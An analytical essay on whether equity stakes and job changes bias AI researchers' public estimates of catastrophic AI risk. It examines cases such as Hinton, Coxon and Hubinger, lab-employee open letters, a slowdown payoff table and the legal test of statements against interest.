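Investigators would then ask the same people again after the shares had risen or the grant had arrived. Suppose, with invented figures, that the average estimate fell from 20 to 16 per cent among employees with large gains and from 20 to 19 among those with small ones. The estimated effect of the money would be

(16 − 20) − (19 − 20) = −3 points.

If individual estimates typically moved by 15 points between the two surveys, the study would need about 390 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect that size. That is about 15 per cent of Anthropic's workforce, so the study would probably need the company's help. The company might not want anyone to publish a finding that its shares made staff less worried.

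The Forecasting Research Institute could cheaply start testing whether financial stakes affect forecasts. In June 2026 it asked members of its panel to update forecasts they had made the previous summer about AI's effect on society by 2040. Asking them two more questions, about shares and grants, would show whether members whose stakes had grown changed their forecasts differently from the rest. Few members probably own much equity in AI labs, so the comparison could detect only a large effect.

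## What people say when their stakes change

Until someone surveys AI researchers before and after their stakes change, the closest substitute is what people have said publicly before and after changing jobs.

### Why one person's record helps

Lab staff and professors differ in age, training and temperament as well as in their stakes, so any of these could explain why they answer a survey differently. Age, training and temperament change little when one person switches jobs, so they can't explain why that person says something different a month later.

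When someone's stated view changes after she leaves a job, her reason for leaving might explain the change. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab researcher believes in January that the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent, and says so. By April she believes 15 per cent but says 8, to avoid embarrassing her employer. She resigns in May and says 15. Someone who compares January with May might conclude that leaving changed her mind, but her estimate had already risen by April and was why she resigned. Comparing April with May is better, because it shows the 7 points she was holding back.

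News about AI can also change people's views around the time they switch jobs, so it helps to compare them with people whose stakes stayed the same over the same months. The public hears mostly from people who speak out when they leave. If 50 researchers leave a lab in a year and two publish warnings, newspapers will write about those two and ignore the 48 who wanted more money or a shorter commute.

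### Geoffrey Hinton and Google

Hinton joined Google in 2013, when it paid $44 million for the company he had founded with two students (Fortune, 2023). In a podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he says he needed several million dollars to make sure his son, who has learning difficulties, would never end up on the street. He was 75 when he resigned and had presumably had that money for years, so leaving cost him little.

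Geoffrey Hinton had voiced some fears while Google employed him. In 2015 he told the New Yorker that human-level AI wouldn't arrive before 2070 and that political systems would use it to terrorise people. By March 2023 he was more worried. *CBS interview with Geoffrey Hinton published March 25th, 2023*, a LessWrong post, quotes him saying he now expected general-purpose AI within 20 years, though until recently he had expected it to take 20 to 50. Asked about the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he laughed, declined to give a number and said it was "not inconceivable".

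Geoffrey Hinton announced his departure from Google on 1 May 2023. The next day Fortune (2023) reported an interview in which he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. He hadn't signed the March letter asking for a pause, but on 30 May he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. Since then he has usually put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. In 2024 he said that his own figure was above 50 per cent and that he quoted the lower one out of respect for colleagues who disagreed.

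Hinton seems to have changed his mind before he left Google. He describes a "eureka month or two" there, when he saw ChatGPT, watched one of Google's own models explain a joke, and realised how much better digital systems are than brains at sharing what they learn. Yoshua Bengio became much more worried at about the same time, though he was a university professor and had no such job to leave. New models therefore explain Hinton's change of mind better than his resignation does.

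Leaving Google did make Hinton more outspoken, though he has given different accounts of why he left. Fast Company Middle East's *‘Godfather of AI’ quit Google to speak freely of the dangers* quotes him as saying in 2023 that he couldn't discuss safety without worrying about Google's business "as long as I'm paid by Google". In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, he says he left to "blow the whistle". By 2025 he was saying that he had left mainly because he wanted to retire, and that wanting to talk freely at a conference had affected only the date. He added that Google had encouraged him to stay and work on safety.

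These accounts agree that Google didn't threaten Hinton. He said in 2025 that "you kind of censor yourself" because damaging the company that employs you feels wrong. Bengio told The Irish Times in 2023 that Hinton could have stayed and spoken out but was too loyal to do it. If loyalty kept him quiet, even very strong whistleblower laws would leave a lot of self-censorship in place, because they only protect people from retaliation.

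Hinton also pointed out that his praise of Google would be more credible once he had left. He then said it had acted "very responsibly", which probably deserves more trust than the same praise from a current employee.

### Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon

Sharma led safeguards research at Anthropic and resigned in February 2026. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) quotes his letter, which said that "the world is in peril". He blamed a set of connected crises, of which AI was only one, and said he hoped to study poetry. He had worked there for more than two years, so on a normal four-year vesting schedule he would have kept over half of his original shares and given up the rest, but the amounts aren't public. He doesn't seem to have published an estimate of catastrophic risk before or after leaving. His resignation is evidence that he was unhappy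 with something, and sounding alarmed about AI wouldn't help him in a poetry career, but his case is weak evidence of how a stake affects someone's estimate.

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) quotes his accusation that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

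He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). The size of his grant isn't public, but a grant worth $2 million at May's valuation of $965 billion would have been worth about $3.1 million at the November offer price, ignoring dilution. He would have had to work for four years to receive all of his shares, so he gave up pay he had not yet earned. It was still a large sacrifice, because he left the AI industry altogether and no other industry was likely to pay him as much.

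Coxon still holds shares in OpenAI, which might benefit from a scandal that hurt only Anthropic, but he accused both companies in the same sentence. His post also brought him attention, with more than 115 million views within about a day. Someone who wanted only attention would probably have accused Anthropic of a specific cover-up, but he told Mills that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors and was worried about what competitive pressure would do in future.

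He doesn't appear to have warned publicly about extinction before he resigned. But State of AI reports that he joined Anthropic for its reputation for safety, so he was probably already worried when he arrived.

### Moves towards bigger stakes

If equity makes people complacent, safety researchers who join labs should give lower estimates after a few years.

Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025, but he has had a stake in the company since 2021, when Daniela Amodei, already his wife, co-founded it. Comparing his statements from just before and just after he was hired would therefore miss the change in his stake. He has written a great deal about how AI could defeat humanity, but doesn't seem to have published comparable estimates from before 2021 and after 2025.

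Joe Carlsmith left a clearer record. In 2021, while working at Open Philanthropy, he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent. He raised this to more than 10 per cent the following year. When he announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, he wrote that companies like it were building a technology with a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. His estimate evidently hadn't fallen by the time he took the job. But he wrote the announcement before he could have received any shares, and motivated reasoning might take years to have an effect.

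Evan Hubinger has been at Anthropic since early 2023, when he left MIRI, and now leads its alignment science team. The day after Coxon resigned, Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the decade above 10 per cent. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under control. MIRI's leaders would give a much higher figure than Hubinger's, but this doesn't show that joining Anthropic changed his view, because he may always have been less pessimistic than they were, and "above 10 per cent" is only a minimum. His shares must have risen enormously in value, but he still didn't think the danger was small.

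In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that language models understood human values better than MIRI had expected, and that this was a hopeful sign. In April 2025 he, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left the nonprofit Epoch AI to found Mechanize, which aims to automate all work. A critic could say that the new business gives him a reason to play down the danger. The company can't have caused his earlier optimism, though he now has more to lose by giving it up.

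Ilya Sutskever kept warning about the dangers of AI after he co-founded a company to build it. In July 2023 he co-wrote OpenAI's announcement of its Superalignment team, and the announcement said that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. He left in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $32 billion within a year. In 2026 he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the lab employees' statement (Willison, 2026). But his company presents safety as its whole purpose, so he had no commercial reason to stop talking about the danger.

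None of these records shows a clear fall. They are a poor sample, because people who publish their estimates and explain their career moves are unusually committed to the subject. An engineer who was mildly worried about AI risk when she joined a lab, and stopped thinking about it when her shares vested, wouldn't appear in any of them.

### Warnings from people who still hold shares

In June 2024, 13 people published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which listed human extinction among the possible dangers. Four of them still worked at OpenAI, and all four signed anonymously. Two others came from Google DeepMind, including Neel Nanda, the only person to sign by name while working at a frontier lab. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reports the signatories' claim that AI companies had retaliated against people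 who raised safety concerns, but it wrongly describes all 13 as former OpenAI staff.

The letter's signers asked companies to stop using agreements that bar criticism about risk, to set up anonymous ways to report concerns, and not to punish people who go public after everything else has failed. OpenAI had released most former staff from such agreements a few weeks earlier, after Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign one. Former employees with OpenAI shares still depended on the company's goodwill to sell them. But the signers didn't ask anyone to slow down, so granting every request would hardly have affected the value of those shares. Signing was better evidence that someone was willing to annoy a current or former employer than that they were willing to see their shares lose value.

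Two years later, many lab employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* under their own names. It was published on 28 July 2026 and had 1,171 signatures early on and 1,324 within a week. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that the tools are for a slowdown that may never be necessary.

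Signing the letter was safe for most of the employees who did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed, that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. An ambitious employee might have signed to please management. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) reproduces Andrew Trask's estimate of the share of employees who signed, which he calculated by dividing the number of signatures by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn.

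| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's higher share of signatories fits the idea that people are more likely to sign when their leaders approve. It could also be higher because Anthropic has recruited people who worry about AI. But about nine in ten of its staff hadn't signed, so any pressure to sign can't have been very strong.

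The organisers also made the letter easier to sign by leaving out the word "extinction". Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter was "softpedaling". He compared its opening, which says a dramatically better future is possible but not guaranteed, to engineers praising the commute over a bridge that might collapse. Mowshowitz agrees that the letter understates the danger, but thinks stronger wording would have lost signatures. Both are probably right. More people will sign a milder letter, but each signature then reveals less about the signer's views.

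Some signatories said more in personal comments. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". OpenAI had not endorsed anything like a ban, which would probably ruin most of its shareholders.

The warnings in November were less comfortable for the companies. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two labs, who said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely and that some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Staff also told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and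 OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

The article came out five days after Anthropic listed, when its employees couldn't yet sell most of their shares, so any who talked to Mills risked reducing the value of shares they had to keep. The price rose over the following week, so the article did no obvious harm.

The sources were anonymous, so they can't have been looking for fame, and their employers will find it harder to punish them. But readers can't check what else they had at stake. Some didn't work at either company, and some may have leaked because they were losing an argument inside one. Claims that secret models are extraordinarily powerful can also help a lab's valuation, though the claim that nobody can control them is much less useful for sales.

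### A joint slowdown and a lone one

Axios describes the labs' reluctance to slow down alone as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be safer if all the labs slowed down, but each lab does better by continuing. Suppose an employee's shares are worth $4 million when her lab and its main rival both race. The table gives invented values for those shares depending on which labs slow down.

| | Rival races | Rival slows |
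|---|---|---|
| Her lab races | $4.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Her lab slows | $2.4 million | $3.8 million |

A lone slowdown would cost her $1.6 million, and a joint one would cost her $200,000. *Pacing the Frontier* asks only for the tools to carry out a joint slowdown. If there is a 10 per cent chance that governments use them, her expected loss from the whole campaign is about $20,000, and her own signature accounts for a tiny part of that. A joint slowdown might even make her richer if it let the labs sell each model for longer.

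The real loss could be much bigger than $200,000, because AI companies' share prices depend on rapid growth. An employee who sold her shares and bought an index fund would still lose something, since roughly 40 per cent of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios.

So a government-led slowdown probably protects employees' shares better than a slowdown by their own lab. But someone who cared only about safety might ask for the same thing, because the world is hardly any safer if one lab stops and its rival builds the same model three months later. Asking for joint action therefore doesn't show which motive someone has. A better test would be to ask signatories whether they would support a joint slowdown long enough to badly reduce the value of their own shares, as Carroll's ban would.

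### When a statement against interest is informative

A statement against interest is a claim that would harm the speaker's interests if people believed it or acted on it. American courts normally exclude second-hand statements, but they admit some statements against interest when the speaker can't testify, on the theory that people seldom tell lies that hurt themselves.

The Supreme Court narrowed the exception in 1994. A man caught with cocaine had confessed to carrying it but said it belonged to someone else, Fredel Williamson. The court held that the exception covers only the parts of a confession that incriminate the speaker, because people often mix truth with claims that help them. The same caution applies to Hubinger's reply. His admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence was awkward for him and for the company, which was about to publish its prospectus. He also said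 the risk from current models is low, citing Anthropic's own risk report. That may well be true, but the claim suited his employer, so the admission next to it doesn't make it more credible.

A warning is weak evidence of sincerity if the speaker risks nothing by giving it, as is the approved answer in Anthropic's culture interview. Risk discourages people who don't mean what they say. Suppose 30 per cent of a lab's staff think the danger is grave. If they could lose their jobs for giving a warning, perhaps only 10 per cent of the believers and 0.5 per cent of the others will give it, and 90 per cent of the people giving it will be sincere. Now suppose that a warning also brings fame or a book contract, and the share of the others who give it rises to 5 per cent. Only 46 per cent of the people giving it will then be sincere, even though they still risk their jobs.

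A new employer can have the same effect. Jan Leike publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety when he resigned in May 2024, and he joined Anthropic less than two weeks later. Anthropic had good reason to welcome someone who said its main competitor neglected safety. He may have been right about OpenAI, but the move makes it look as though he gave up less by criticising it than he would have if he had left the industry.

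Leopold Aschenbrenner did well after OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. Two months later he published a long series of essays arguing that human-level AI was close and that the labs' security was poor. He then launched an investment fund to profit from the growth of AI, and by the following year it managed more than $1.5 billion. Anthropic's founders also left OpenAI partly over safety, and their shares were worth about $140 billion at the offer price.

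None of them could have counted on those rewards when they spoke or left. The test of their sincerity is what they expected to lose at the time, so Anthropic's later success doesn't prove that its founders left for money. But researchers who leave a lab today know how well some of their predecessors did, so leaving is less convincing evidence of sincerity than it was in 2020. Sought-after researchers may also face little risk of punishment. Semafor joked that Anthropic should warn investors that staff might quit if it stopped them frightening the public on social media.

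By these standards, Coxon's warning is fairly good evidence that he is sincere, since he gave up the shares and had no new AI job to go to. It is much weaker evidence that he is right. He told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027 in the most aggressive scenarios, and how much he gave up does not affect whether that happens.
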